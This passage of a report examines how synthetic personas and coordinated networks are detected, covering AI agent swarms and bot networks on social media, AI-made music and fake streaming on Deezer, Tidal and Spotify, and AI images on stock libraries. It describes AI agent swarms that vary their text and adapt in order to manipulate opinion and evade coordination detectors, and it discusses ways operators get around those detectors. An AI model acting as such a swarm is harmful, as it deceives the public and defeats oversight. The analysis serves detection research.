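*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that four accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of the total. The comments appeared to come from varied prompts, but a 12-second gap in their timing pointed to a single human controller. An operator who produces a third of a site's comments is conspicuous, so the case shows only that varied text is not enough to conceal a network.

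### The warning about AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of a much more capable kind of network, the malicious AI swarm. They define it as a group of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

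In their view, agents with different slang, pictures and posting rhythms would show fewer signs of coordination. The agents could also test many versions of a message and spread the most successful ones. A swarm could make an opinion seem popular in many communities at once, and people often adjust their views to what others appear to think.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms and governments respond. They note that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016, and that the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI could remove some of the limits of human-run campaigns like this one.

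The Telegram experiment supports the warning's claim about detection, since varied wording and timing defeated the older methods. There is much less evidence that swarms are already common. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks in Africa, finds that the components exist but that nobody has yet proved wide deployment of fully autonomous swarms. It distinguishes swarms from networks of synthetic personas that people still direct.

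The largest recent measurement, *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano et al., 2026), found far cruder activity. It examined Chinese-language accounts whose posts X had classified as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026. It counted a text as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one had posted it more than three times, and an account as coordinated if such texts made up at least half of its posts.

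By this definition, 734,173 accounts had published about 495 million coordinated posts. Most of the content was not political, and most reactions in the large discussions came from other coordinated accounts. X had suspended 96.8% of the coordinated accounts, compared with 22.0% of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts.

Even these operators varied their texts slightly, but simple cleaning was enough to undo the changes. The most common text appeared in 65.6 million posts, only 2,327 of which matched it exactly before the researchers removed emoji, links, spaces and similar differences.

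The study shows that crude networks are still very common and that X eventually catches most of them. But it is weak evidence against the warning about swarms, because searching for repeated text cannot find accounts that never repeat themselves.

Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing detectors against simulated swarms. But when Antonakaki and Ioannidis built an AI simulation of the Telegram channels, every detector failed in it. The simulated ordinary messages were about 40 times more alike than the real ones, so a campaign could not stand out. Planting simulated campaigns in real data avoids this problem but requires access to real data.

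### Aged and stolen accounts

Account age did not reveal the fox8 botnet, and Yang and Menczer do not report how the operator obtained such old accounts. If an operator buys or steals an account, the account's behavior may still change abruptly, as Katyal expects of stolen accounts.

Ariyarathne and colleagues developed a way to measure changes in an account's behavior. They write its posts, reposts and replies as one string of symbols and the kinds of content it posts as another. They then divide the strings into sessions and measure how much each session differs from the one before, on a scale from 0 to 1. Genuine accounts in their data mostly had differences between 0.1 and 0.3. Some bots hardly changed, while others changed drastically, possibly because an operator had given them a new purpose. The Russian troll account @TEN_GOP, for example, switched suddenly between ordinary-looking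 and repetitive behavior.

The researchers compared this method with three established ways to detect coordination, on fox8 and on 32 influence campaigns. The table gives F1 scores.

| Signal | fox8 | Average of 32 campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting the same posts | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Using the same hashtags | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Being active at the same times | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Similar changes in behavior | 0.94 | 0.88 |

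Two signals that identified fox8 almost perfectly did much worse on the other campaigns, which used a wider range of tactics. The fox8 figures were probably too high because the genuine accounts came from older collections and had little chance to repost the same posts or be active at the same times.

Behavior change was the most consistent signal, but the test was easier than a real search. The classifier compared each account with labelled accounts from the same campaign, so the 0.88 score measures how well it finds more members of a campaign that investigators already know about. The researchers also chose the settings that gave the best results. In the Spanish campaign, shared reposts scored higher than behavior change (0.98 versus 0.81).

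A sudden change can also be innocent, because people start businesses, return after a long absence or become interested in politics. It is therefore a reason to investigate an account. An operator who keeps an account's habits steady while it ages will not produce such a change, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that the owner is genuine.

### Automated accounts that belong to real people

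For years, bot detectors could treat signs of automation as signs of deception, with some well-known exceptions. Fox News's Twitter account, for instance, has repetitive patterns that reflect automation, as Ariyarathne and colleagues point out, but it does not impersonate anyone.

Such exceptions are becoming common. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through a user's connected accounts. If the user also lets an agent write posts or reviews, the text will be machine-made and the timing may be regular, even though the person and the purchases are real.

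Schroeder and colleagues see possible benefits in such tools if users disclose them and do not impersonate anyone. An agent could help people join public debate if they lack time or do not write the language well. A platform that removes every automated account would exclude these people.

Personal agents may also make unrelated users look coordinated, because thousands of customers of the same product could end up with similar phrasing and similar reactions to the same news. Evidence that an account is automated is less useful than it was when few genuine users had software acting for them. Better evidence of a synthetic persona would be that one operator controls many accounts that claim to be different people, or that the person behind an account does not exist.

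### Who gets wrongly flagged

People also mistake genuine accounts for bots. In the experiment by Cresci and colleagues, paid participants classified 8% of genuine users as spambots. Errors by software can be more damaging because they may fall repeatedly on the same groups.

Detection errors can differ by language. Yang and Menczer warn that the OpenAI classifier they used was unreliable on text in languages other than English. On X, about 69% of the Chinese-language accounts that Ichikawa and colleagues examined were coordinated, and in a one-month comparison the share was about six times as high as among Japanese-language accounts. A classifier trained on these data could learn to treat writing in Chinese as suspicious in itself and wrongly flag accounts among the remaining 31%.

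When Antonakaki and Ioannidis used similarity of meaning to find campaigns on Telegram, the false positives were unevenly spread across political perspectives. Channels with an Israeli perspective produced only 5% of the messages about the conflict in their data, because the study covered English and Russian while the large Israeli news channels publish in Hebrew. A detector trained on so few examples from a group has little chance to learn how that group normally behaves.

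Political movements naturally produce coordination signals because their supporters share slogans, respond to the same events and sometimes organise openly. Luceri and colleagues warn that somebody could use coordination detection to suppress activists. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to discredit opponents by falsely calling them bots.

### What researchers can no longer see

Checking for such errors requires data on ordinary accounts, which platforms have made harder to obtain. Yang and Menczer collected fox8 through Twitter's interface for researchers. Twitter then ended free access to it, and Yang and Menczer warned that repeating their analysis or finding new botnets the same way might become impossible.

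Data from other platforms has different gaps. TikTok's research interface provided too little information about reposts for Luceri and colleagues to study them, and they relied on a third-party program to collect comments. Telegram publishes no data on the accounts it removes. Ichikawa and colleagues could check whether X had suspended accounts, but X does not publish its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how many suspensions were mistakes.

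Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to give independent researchers access that protects users' privacy. They also want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated activity and to let its owner contest the flag. Until researchers have newer data, they will keep testing detectors on old networks. Three of the detectors published in 2026 used fox8, a network whose operator carelessly posted ChatGPT's refusals in 2023.

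## Music streaming platforms' records

Outside researchers rarely see a streaming service's records of plays and royalties. But Deezer runs a content classifier on the audio and fraud detection on the plays, and publishes figures from both. These figures are the best available evidence of how often AI-made music and fake listening occur together, although Deezer produces them itself.

### The rise in AI-made uploads

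Deezer counted about 10,000 fully AI-made tracks a day when it introduced its classifier in January 2025. Later counts come from Deezer's own statements and from McEvoy's *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* (2025), MN2S's *Spotify Removes 75 Million "Spammy Tracks"*, Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* and Venable's *Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (2026). The last column is calculated from the two before it.

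| Date | AI-made tracks per day | Share of uploads | Other tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | | |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| Autumn 2025 | over 30,000 | | |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | nearly 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | |

The number of other tracks hardly changed, so AI-made music accounts for almost all the growth in uploads. These are counts of tracks rather than artists, and one operator can upload thousands of tracks.

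### Why fake plays earn money

Streaming services typically pay royalties from a common pool, divided according to plays. Suppose 1,000 subscribers each pay $10 a month, $7 of which goes into the pool, and each plays 500 tracks. The pool is $7,000, and each of the 500,000 plays earns 1.4 cents. If an operator then buys one more subscription and uses software to play their own tracks 10,000 times, the pool grows by only $7, but the operator's tracks collect about $137. The other artists together lose about $130.

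This is profitable only because subscription revenue is pooled. If each subscriber's $7 went only to the artists that subscriber played, the operator would get back $7 for every $10 spent.

McEvoy reports that Deezer limits the profit by counting only a user's first 1,000 streams in full. Plays beyond that earn much less. With such a monthly cap, the operator in the example would collect about $14 instead of $137, plus a little for the extra plays. The operator would then need many accounts to earn a significant amount, and each account adds cost and leaves records.

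Operators used to upload a few tracks and play them millions of times, which made it easy to notice unknown artists with huge audiences. AI lets them upload far more tracks and play each one only a few thousand times, as in the scheme to which the musician Michael Smith pleaded guilty in 2026. This hides the artists, so fraud detection relies heavily on examining the accounts that play the tracks.

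### How a service recognises fake listening

Deezer has used machine learning to find fraudulent listening since 2017. Streaming services keep their exact detection rules secret, but their records can reveal several general patterns, none of which is proof on its own.

| Record | Pattern that suggests fake plays | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Many accounts open together and behave alike | A promotion attracts a lot of new customers |
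| Devices | A large number of accounts share a few devices or one connection | Students share a university network |
| Timing | Music plays day and night without a break | A shop leaves its music on |
| Range of music | Many accounts play the same obscure artists and little else | A small band has devoted fans |
| Payouts | Royalties for many seemingly unrelated artists go to one recipient | A record label collects for its artists |

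Several patterns together are much stronger evidence than any one alone. A shop may play music all day, but it has no reason to share a device with 200 other accounts that play the same 50 unknown artists.

Operators can disguise some of these patterns, and McEvoy describes businesses that openly sell fake streams and advertise AI tools for inventing listeners. If a seller uses the same accounts for many customers, however, the overlap in those customers' listeners is a sign of coordination. An operator who spreads plays across several services leaves each service with less evidence. Spotify, SoundCloud, the distributor TuneCore and other companies formed the Music Fights Fraud Alliance in 2023 to act against fraud together.

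### How much fraud involves AI-made tracks

AI-made tracks account for 1–3% of plays on Deezer. In 2025, up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent, compared with 8% of plays across the whole catalogue. At the 85% rate, fraudulent plays of AI-made tracks make up about 1–2.5% of all plays, and fraudulent plays of other tracks make up about 5.5–7%.

| | If AI tracks get 1% of plays | If AI tracks get 3% of plays |
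|---|---|---|
| Fraud on AI-made tracks, as a share of all plays | 0.85% | 2.55% |
| Fraud on other tracks, as a share of all plays | 7.15% | 5.45% |
| Share of all fraud that falls on other tracks | 89% | 68% |
| Chance that a play of another track is fraudulent | 7.2% | 5.6% |

A play of a track the classifier flags is up to 15 times as likely to be fraudulent as a play of an unflagged track, so the flag is strong evidence of fraud. But a service that looked for fraud only on flagged tracks would miss at least two thirds of it.

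The figures in this calculation do not match exactly. "Up to 85%" is a maximum, and a lower average would put even more of the fraud on other tracks. The 8% and 85% are for 2025, while Deezer still gave 1–3% as the AI share of plays in mid-2026. According to a post on Deezer's community site, that share was only 0.5% in June 2025, which would put about 95% of fraud on other tracks. The conclusion is therefore fairly safe for 2025, but it could be out of date if operators moved to AI-made tracks in large numbers during 2026.

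"Other tracks" also include AI-made ones that the classifier missed. And all the fraud figures cover only the fraud that Deezer detected.

The 85% figure may also not be typical of other services. Deezer keeps AI-made tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which reduces genuine listening but not bot plays, because operators choose what bots play. Fraud would probably be a smaller share of plays on a service that recommended this music. Deezer has not explained whether its fraud detection treats an AI flag as suspicious in itself. If it does, the 85% partly reflects that choice, just as Yelp's filter partly determined which reviews counted as fake.

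Estimates of the money at stake often confuse uploads with plays. McEvoy quotes Morgan Hayduk of Beatdapp, a company that sells fraud detection. Hayduk thinks Deezer's figure of 18% for AI-made uploads roughly holds across the industry and that at least a billion dollars is being lost. But an upload that nobody plays earns nothing, so the share of plays matters more. Streaming revenue was about $20 billion in 2024. If Deezer's rates applied everywhere, fraudulent plays would account for about $1.6 billion of that, including $170 million to $510 million from fraudulent plays of AI-made tracks. Fraudsters receive less because services keep part of the revenue and exclude the fraud they detect.

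### AI-made tracks with real listeners

Even if the 85% figure is accurate, at least 15% of plays on AI-made tracks were not detected as fraudulent. Deezer has published other evidence that people listen to this music. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-made track in their playlists. In an Ipsos survey for Deezer, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists had none.

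The 57% figure is less dramatic than it sounds because a single track is enough to count. It also covers people who moved from other services, who may not be typical listeners, and having a track in a playlist does not mean playing it often.

Some of these tracks could be human-made and wrongly flagged. If the classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000 human-made tracks, someone who brings 1,000 of them has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong flag (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). Errors at that rate would explain the whole 57% only if people typically brought about 8,400 tracks each. Most of the 57% therefore probably have AI-made music, unless the true error rate is much higher than Deezer reports.

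A service that treated every AI-made track as fraudulent would therefore penalise music that many people chose, usually without knowing how it was made.

### Deezer's rule for removing tracks

In July 2026, Deezer announced that it would remove AI-made tracks that are used for streaming fraud or that nobody has played for at least six months. The rule combines the content classifier with economic signals.

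| Plays | Classifier flags the track as AI-made | Classifier does not flag the track |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | Deezer removes the track and pays nothing for the fraudulent plays | The track can stay, but Deezer pays nothing for the fraudulent plays |
| None for six months | Deezer removes the track | The track stays |
| Genuine | The track stays with an AI label, but Deezer does not recommend it | The track stays |

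Some reports describe a harsher policy than Deezer does. Music In Africa, for example, writes that Deezer excludes all detected AI-made tracks from royalties. In its July statement, Deezer says that it excludes fraudulent plays, and that ending royalties for AI-made music in general is a possible later step that needs careful thought.

Requiring two signals protects genuine musicians from removal for fraud, because a human-made track would have to receive a false AI flag and also attract fraudulent plays, which should rarely happen together. The protection is much weaker for unplayed tracks. A beginner's songs may easily go six months without a listener, and a false AI flag would then be enough for removal. The musician would lose the chance of finding an audience later, though no current income.

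Removing tracks used for fraud makes the operator produce new ones, which is cheap with AI. Removing unplayed tracks mainly reduces clutter, since they earn nothing. Neither part of the rule depends on whether the artist exists, so an invented band whose AI-made songs have real fans can stay, as can a ghost artist with human-made recordings.

### Deezer's accuracy claims

Deezer gives its classifier's accuracy as 99.8%. It says the classifier misses about two in 1,000 AI-made tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made ones, so the 99.8% is the share of AI-made tracks it catches. On a day with 90,000 tracks of each kind, the classifier would miss about 180 AI-made tracks and wrongly flag at most nine human-made ones. That would be up to about 3,300 wrong flags a year, but well over 99.9% of all flags would be right.

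Deezer also applies its label to whole albums to reduce mistakes. This presumably helps when several tracks provide evidence, but a musician who releases one song at a time doesn't benefit.

Deezer's false positive rate is more plausible than its miss rate, because Deezer can measure misses only on tracks whose origin it knows. A disguised track that passes as human on the live service is not counted. In laboratory tests by Liu and colleagues, an earlier method published by Deezer's researchers missed almost 94% of AI-made tracks after changes to pitch or tempo. The system Deezer uses now may be much better, but its 99.8% figure does not establish how well it detects files that operators have altered.

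Deezer also has a commercial interest in these claims. Since January 2026, it has offered the classifier to other streaming services, distributors and rights organisations. Billboard uses it to identify AI-made tracks in its charts, and Sacem, the French society that collects royalties for songwriters, has tested it. Customers are more likely to buy the classifier if they think AI uploads are a serious threat and it rarely makes mistakes. Even the small share of plays on AI-made tracks helps advertise the classifier, because Deezer attributes this to its own measures.

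Tidal, a competitor that uses a different supplier's classifier, found that 43% of recent deliveries were fully AI-made, close to Deezer's 44% in April 2026. This makes it unlikely that Deezer has greatly exaggerated the number of AI uploads. It is weaker evidence that the classifiers miss very few AI tracks, because both suppliers train on output from the same well-known generators and could miss the same ones.

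### Tidal's ban

Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* reports that Tidal stopped paying royalties for wholly AI-generated tracks on 29 June 2026 and began labelling them on 15 July. Tidal defined these as songs in which every component came from generative AI, according to 404 Media's *Tidal says it won't pay royalties for AI generated music*.

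On 24 November, Tidal went further and announced that it would ban such tracks from 9 December. It expects to finish deleting about 29 million of them by early 2027 and to reject 80,000 to 85,000 submissions a day. Houghton (2026), in *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks*, gives the company's figures:

- Wholly AI-made tracks made up 43% of deliveries over 90 days, and more than 60% on 6 November.
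- About 27 million tracks, or 6.3% of the catalogue, already had the AI label.
- Tidal attributed 94% of the labelled tracks to Suno.
- In the previous three months, nobody had played 96% of them.

Ending royalties evidently did not stop the uploads. Distributors can deliver one track to many streaming services at once, so an operator probably loses little when a small service stops paying. The high share from Suno may also mean that Tidal's classifier recognises Suno's output better than that of other generators.

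Tidal argued for the ban partly by saying that AI uploads were burying human artists and diverting royalties from them. The 96% figure weakens this argument because tracks without plays divert no royalties, and labelled tracks had earned none since June. The better argument is that AI uploads clutter the catalogue. The remaining 4%, about 1.1 million tracks, had at least one play, but Tidal did not report how many of those plays were genuine.

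Unlike Deezer's rule, Tidal's ban depends on content alone. Stereogum's *Tidal Bans AI-Generated Music* (2026) explains that it applies if the distributor declares a track AI-made or if Tidal's tools detect that it is. A songwriter who uses Suno to record her own lyrics and releases the result under her real name could lose the track if Tidal judges the recording wholly AI-made, whereas an invented singer can stay if the operator adds a human guitarist to the AI vocals. The ban will remove many synthetic personas, but only because their recordings are fully AI-made.

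Tidal's plan therefore depends on the classifier, which comes from Ircam Amplify, the commercial arm of a French research institute for music and sound. The company claims a false positive rate below 0.02%. Tidal's figures imply a catalogue of roughly 430 million tracks, about 400 million of them without the AI label. Even at 0.02%, the classifier would wrongly flag up to 80,000 human-made tracks already in the catalogue, equal to 0.3% of the tracks Tidal plans to delete, and about 20 more every day among new deliveries.

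Boles (2026), in *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*, notes that the 0.02% is the supplier's claim, not an audited result, and that no report of the ban described an appeals process. Under a version of Tidal's policy from before the ban, artists could contact support about wrong labels, and the company might consider additional information about how they made the track. Such a review matters more when a wrong flag leads to deletion, because a label is easier to correct.

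### Spotify's 75 million removals

In September 2025, Spotify announced that it had removed over 75 million "spammy" tracks in the previous 12 months. TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* (2026) instead reports that Spotify removed 75 million AI-generated tracks "in 2025 alone". In October 2026, Spotify again gave a total of over 75 million removals, but without a period, as EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) points out. This may be the same total, so adding the two figures could count the same removals twice.

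The 75 million tracks Spotify removed were probably not all AI-made either. In its 2025 statement, Spotify describes spam as mass uploads, duplicates, misleading search terms and artificially short tracks, none of which requires AI. Deezer labelled 13.4 million tracks as AI-made in 2025. Unless Spotify received several times as many, most of the tracks it removed were not AI-made.

Spotify also kept more than 50 million tracks out of its recommendations in 2026, without necessarily removing them. It judges tracks by a combination of listener responses, uploader behavior, track metadata, and results from several outside AI detectors. Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges* (2026) quotes Spotify as saying that no single signal is enough and that AI detection will become harder as generators improve. Spotify has not published error rates for this system, so its accuracy cannot be compared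 with Deezer's or Tidal's.

When the evidence is uncertain, reducing recommendations limits the harm to wrongly flagged musicians, who lose potential new listeners but keep existing fans and the royalties from their plays. Similarly, Spotify introduced its spam filter gradually to avoid penalising the wrong uploaders.

### Artists penalised for plays they did not buy

Fraud detection can identify fake plays without identifying who paid for them. A musician may hire a promoter who secretly uses bots, or somebody may add the song to a playlist that bots listen to. A bot operator may also have the bots play genuine artists to make the bots' listening look more natural, and a rival could buy plays to get a musician into trouble.

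Small artists are the most exposed to penalties for fake plays. If a playlist adds 4,000 fake plays a month to each of two songs, one with 400 genuine monthly plays and the other with 400,000, then 91% of the first song's plays are fake but only 1% of the second's. A rule that penalises tracks with mostly fake plays would therefore penalise only the small artist, although neither artist did anything wrong.

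Deezer gives a false positive rate for its AI classifier but not for its fraud detection. If its fraud detection wrongly flagged 1% of genuine plays, those mistakes would make up about 12% of the plays it counted as fraudulent. Mistakes may also fall repeatedly on the same artists, such as those whose fans play one album all day or whose music people leave on while they sleep.

The harm from a mistaken fraud finding depends on the penalty. If a service only excludes the fake plays from royalties, an innocent artist keeps the royalties from real listeners. If it withholds all of the artist's royalties or removes the track, the artist loses income because of somebody else's fraud. Venable warns that fraud indicators can be wrong and that services should not share them with one another without protecting legitimate musicians. Otherwise, an error that one service could correct might affect an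 artist on all of them.

Services could use other records to tell a victim from a bot operator before they impose a harsher penalty. If the same bots play hundreds of unrelated artists from one playlist, the playlist's owner is a more likely suspect than any of the musicians. If the bots mostly play artists whose royalties go to one recipient, that recipient is the obvious suspect, unless it is a label or distributor. A musician can add evidence from outside the service, such as concert dates or the contract with a promoter, but only if the service explains what it found and allows an appeal.

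## Stock image marketplaces' records

Stock image libraries record uploads, sales and payouts, as streaming services do, but they publish far less of this data. There is therefore less public evidence of synthetic personas on stock image sites than in music, reviews or social media. It consists mostly of the libraries' rules, outside counts of AI images, and research on what happened when one library began to accept them.

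### How a stock library works

A stock library licenses pictures to businesses, publishers and bloggers. A contributor uploads a picture with a title and keywords, and the library reviews it. If the library accepts it, buyers can find it by searching for its keywords. A picture of a recognisable person also needs a model release, a form in which that person agrees to its commercial use.

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) describes the finances of one of the largest stock image libraries, which it does not name but whose rules closely resemble Adobe Stock's. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of pictures, and the contributor receives 33% of the net price of each. If a $30 plan covers ten pictures, a contributor earns about $1 a month for each one a buyer uses.

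This payment rule prevents a kind of fraud that is common in music. Fake plays can earn more than they cost because streaming royalties come from a common pool, but an operator who licensed their own pictures would get back only a third of the money. A synthetic persona that sells through a stock library therefore normally needs real customers, and its sales may look like anyone else's.

### Synthetic contributors and open sellers

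A synthetic contributor may sell AI images as photographs or, like Eduardo Martins, sell other people's photographs as its own. An open seller of AI images uses a real identity and labels the images. One example is Robert Kneschke, the photographer whose count of Adobe Stock's AI images appeared earlier. His Adobe Stock profile, *Robert Kneschke*, describes him as a Berlin-based producer who offers photos, illustrations, 3D renderings and AI images.

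Real and invented contributors could upload identical pictures, so a content classifier cannot tell them apart. An invented biography probably adds little to sales of commercial pictures, because buyers search by keyword and may never look at the contributor's name. It matters more for news pictures, where editors have to trust the photographer. For commercial pictures, the main benefit of inventing contributors is probably the extra accounts, which help an operator get around upload limits or return after a ban.

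### What the libraries allow

| Library | AI images from contributors | Rules on accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe Stock | Accepts them with a label | Weekly submission limits that vary by account |
| Shutterstock | Refuses them | One account unless Shutterstock permits another; no shared payment account; a tax form before any payout |
| Getty Images and iStock | Refuse files that generative models created or modified, but allow limited retouching with AI tools | Successful applicants sign an agreement with Getty |

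Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines*, updated in June 2026, require contributors to tick a box for every AI-generated submission. If the image shows an invented person, they must tick a second box certifying that the people and property are fictional. This certification replaces the model release, which Adobe still requires for AI images of real people. Contributors may not submit several versions from one prompt or imply that an image shows a real news event. Adobe can remove the content or close the account of anyone who breaks the rules.

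A contributor can use AI to extend a photograph's background or remove a distracting object without declaring it, but must declare adding a person or animal. A classifier could therefore correctly detect AI in an unlabeled photograph whose contributor had followed the rules.

Shutterstock's *Content Policy Updates* gives two reasons for its ban on AI-generated submissions. Contributors must be able to prove that they own what they submit, and Shutterstock cannot verify which model made most AI images, so it cannot make sure that the artists behind the training data are paid. Shutterstock does sell images from its own generator. Stocksy, another library, refuses even a photograph with an AI image as a prop, such as a framed picture on a wall, because the contributor could not supply a valid property release for it.

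A ban on AI images depends on recognising them. When Getty introduced its ban in 2022, it asked users to flag any AI images it missed and was working on filters with the coalition behind the C2PA standard, according to Engadget's *Getty Images bans AI-generated art over copyright concerns*.

A marketplace's account rules affect which coordination signals are useful. At Shutterstock, two contributors who share a payment account are breaking a rule, whatever they sell. MotionElements' *Policy on AI-generated content and contributor accounts* requires people who sell both AI and human-made work to keep the two in separate accounts, so two accounts with one owner are normal there.

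### Counting the labelled images

Adobe (2023) added a search filter that shows or hides labelled AI images, so anyone can count them. Kneschke found 8.5 million in May 2023, or 2.5% of the collection, according to PetaPixel. By April 2025 there were 313 million, alongside 342 million other images. Adobe disputed the percentage, but the statement PetaPixel published included no alternative figure.

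A more recent estimate, from an October 2025 reply on Adobe's forum, *Images are overwhelmingly AI generated* (2025), put the AI share at about 48% and the number of other assets at more than 434 million, which implies roughly 400 million AI items. Digital Camera World's *How Adobe Stock AI Studio is helping brands build better image libraries* (2026) reports that Adobe Stock had nearly a billion assets in 2026, but that figure does not separate out AI images.

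All these counts miss AI images that contributors did not label. A documentary maker complained in *Adobe Stock is no longer fit for professional use* that at least three of ten downloaded clips were AI-made. A designer in PetaPixel's *Designers Complain AI is Making Stock Photo Websites 'Unusable'* (2025) estimated that the option to exclude AI images worked only about half the time. These complaints suggest that mislabelling happens, but they don't show how often, because people who notice a problem are more likely to post and may be wrong.

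### Before and after a library accepted AI images

Goldberg and Lam studied what happened after a stock image library announced in December 2022 that it would accept labelled AI images. It began accepting them six months later. They collected about 3.3 million images by 62,000 contributors under 1,841 narrow search terms, such as "road rage", and treated each term as a separate market. The library continued to ban AI images of real brands, so they used 395 brand names as a comparison group.

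The study uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the brand markets from the change in the others. If uploads rose by 10% in the brand markets and by 50% elsewhere, the estimated effect of AI would be 40 percentage points. The subtraction removes trends that affected the whole library, provided that both groups would have changed similarly without AI.

Goldberg presents a newer version in *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026). The table compares the estimated effects on monthly activity. The 2025 column shows the study's regression coefficients converted to percentages.

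| Measure | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| New images without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active contributors | +89% | +47% |
| Active contributors without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images without AI | −32% | −28% |

Some accounts of the 2025 version give smaller increases. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) and the study's own introduction both report 78% more images and 39% more sales. Those figures treat the coefficients, 0.786 and 0.390, as percentages. The model uses logarithms, so a coefficient of 0.786 means an increase of e^0.786 − 1, or 119%, the figure in the study's results.

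According to both versions, AI images greatly increased supply and sales while human-made work lost ground. Some sellers left early, and in the six months between the announcement and the first AI images, new uploads fell by about 11% and the number of active contributors by about 14%.

The sales figures are approximate because the researchers could see only whether an image had ever sold, not how often. The researchers also relied on labels to identify AI images, so if some contributors passed off AI images as their own work, the true decline in human-made images was larger than the table shows.

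Studies of art-sharing sites also find that human creators respond to AI. Kim, Jin and Lee's *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (2026) found that illustrators on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, uploaded less after a prominent image generator launched. Fu's *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (2026) reports that activity fell on the Chinese site Lofter after it launched an AI generator, but rose at least briefly on another site that banned AI art.

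### Upload volume as a signal

The stock library study does not test whether contributors are real people. It would count one operator's 50 accounts as 50 active contributors, the same as 50 real people who had started using AI. Its evidence on how much AI raises each account's output is also mixed. Dividing the growth in images by the growth in contributors gives about 16% more images per active contributor in the 2025 version and 61% more in the 2026 version. Both figures are averages within narrow markets, so they could miss a contributor who uploads to hundreds of markets at once.

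High upload volume is weak evidence of a synthetic persona where sellers who openly offer AI images also upload a lot. Suppose a library has 100,000 contributors, of whom 1,000 are synthetic and 20,000 openly sell AI images. If 80% of the synthetic contributors, 50% of the open AI sellers and 2% of everyone else exceed some upload rate, only about 6% of the accounts above it are synthetic. If the library had the same number of contributors but no open AI sellers, the share would be about 29%. Many genuine accounts would still exceed the rate, and Waikar notes that some sellers are firms with many photographers and tens of thousands of images.

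Adobe (2025) announced weekly submission limits and a cap on the number of items awaiting review. According to PetaPixel, the limits depend on an account's past acceptance rate, sales and other factors, and Adobe does not publish them. The limits reduce uploads without requiring Adobe to decide who is genuine, but they give operators a reason to open more accounts or buy old ones with good records.

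Measures against high-volume submissions also hurt genuine photographers. Kneschke reported that reviews sometimes took more than two months instead of a few days, and that many photographers had more pictures rejected as too similar to existing ones. One contributor said their acceptance rate had dropped from 95% to 20% or less.

### Comparing the evidence on a contributor

As in the earlier table of what signals cost to fake, the last column contains judgments, not measured costs.

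| Evidence | What it can reveal | Innocent explanation | Does AI make it cheap to fake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | AI generation or editing | An open seller or a permitted edit | Yes |
| Camera metadata, such as date and lens | A history that does not fit the picture | Editing software removed or changed it | It was already cheap, because anyone can edit metadata |
| Raw files and neighbouring frames | Whether the contributor has the originals | The photographer deleted them or used a phone | Partly; a consistent set is much harder to fake than one picture |
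| Upload rate | Output beyond one person's capacity | An agency, an old archive or an open AI seller | AI makes high output cheap, and operators can spread it over accounts |
| Range of subjects | Work that one person could hardly have produced | An agency or a widely travelled photographer | Yes; a generator can produce a wide or a narrow range |
| Sales per image | Unusual demand | An unusual subject | No, because purchases cost money |
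| Signed releases | Whether the models exist | The pictures show no people | The form is cheap to fake, but a model who confirms it is not |
| Payout identity | Accounts with one owner | An agency or a pen name | Hardly |

A library that doubts a photograph can ask the uploader for the raw file, which holds the data the camera recorded before producing a finished picture. It can also ask for the frames taken before and after, since photographers usually take several pictures of a scene. Someone who stole a published photograph is unlikely to have these files. The check takes time, and illustrators have no camera files to show, so it suits a few suspicious accounts better than millions of uploads.

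An account's range of subjects is a poor signal because genuine artists also change theirs. Kim and colleagues found that illustrators who faced more competition from AI began drawing a wider range of franchises, such as Pokémon, and avoided tags popular for AI images. Goldberg finds that AI images in the stock library cluster around similar characteristics, while human-made images have moved into niches. A narrow, repetitive portfolio could belong to an AI seller or to a photographer who specialises in food.

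Sales per image depend heavily on the subject. Before the library accepted AI images, about 82% of new images in the brand markets sold, compared with 24% in the others. A contributor whose pictures rarely sell may therefore be photographing unpopular subjects. Competition from AI also lowers the share of human-made images that sell, which makes a low sales rate harder to interpret.

Model releases help only with pictures of recognisable people, and sellers who are open about using AI can legitimately avoid them by ticking Adobe's "fictional" box. Goldberg and Lam found that new images rose by about 145% in markets consisting mainly of pictures of people, compared with 87% in other markets, so releases did not keep AI images out. Human contributors left the markets for pictures of people somewhat less often, and Goldberg and Lam suggest that releases may help these contributors distinguish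 their work. A synthetic contributor who passes off AI people as real models needs a false release for each one, and the library can expose the false release by trying to contact the model.

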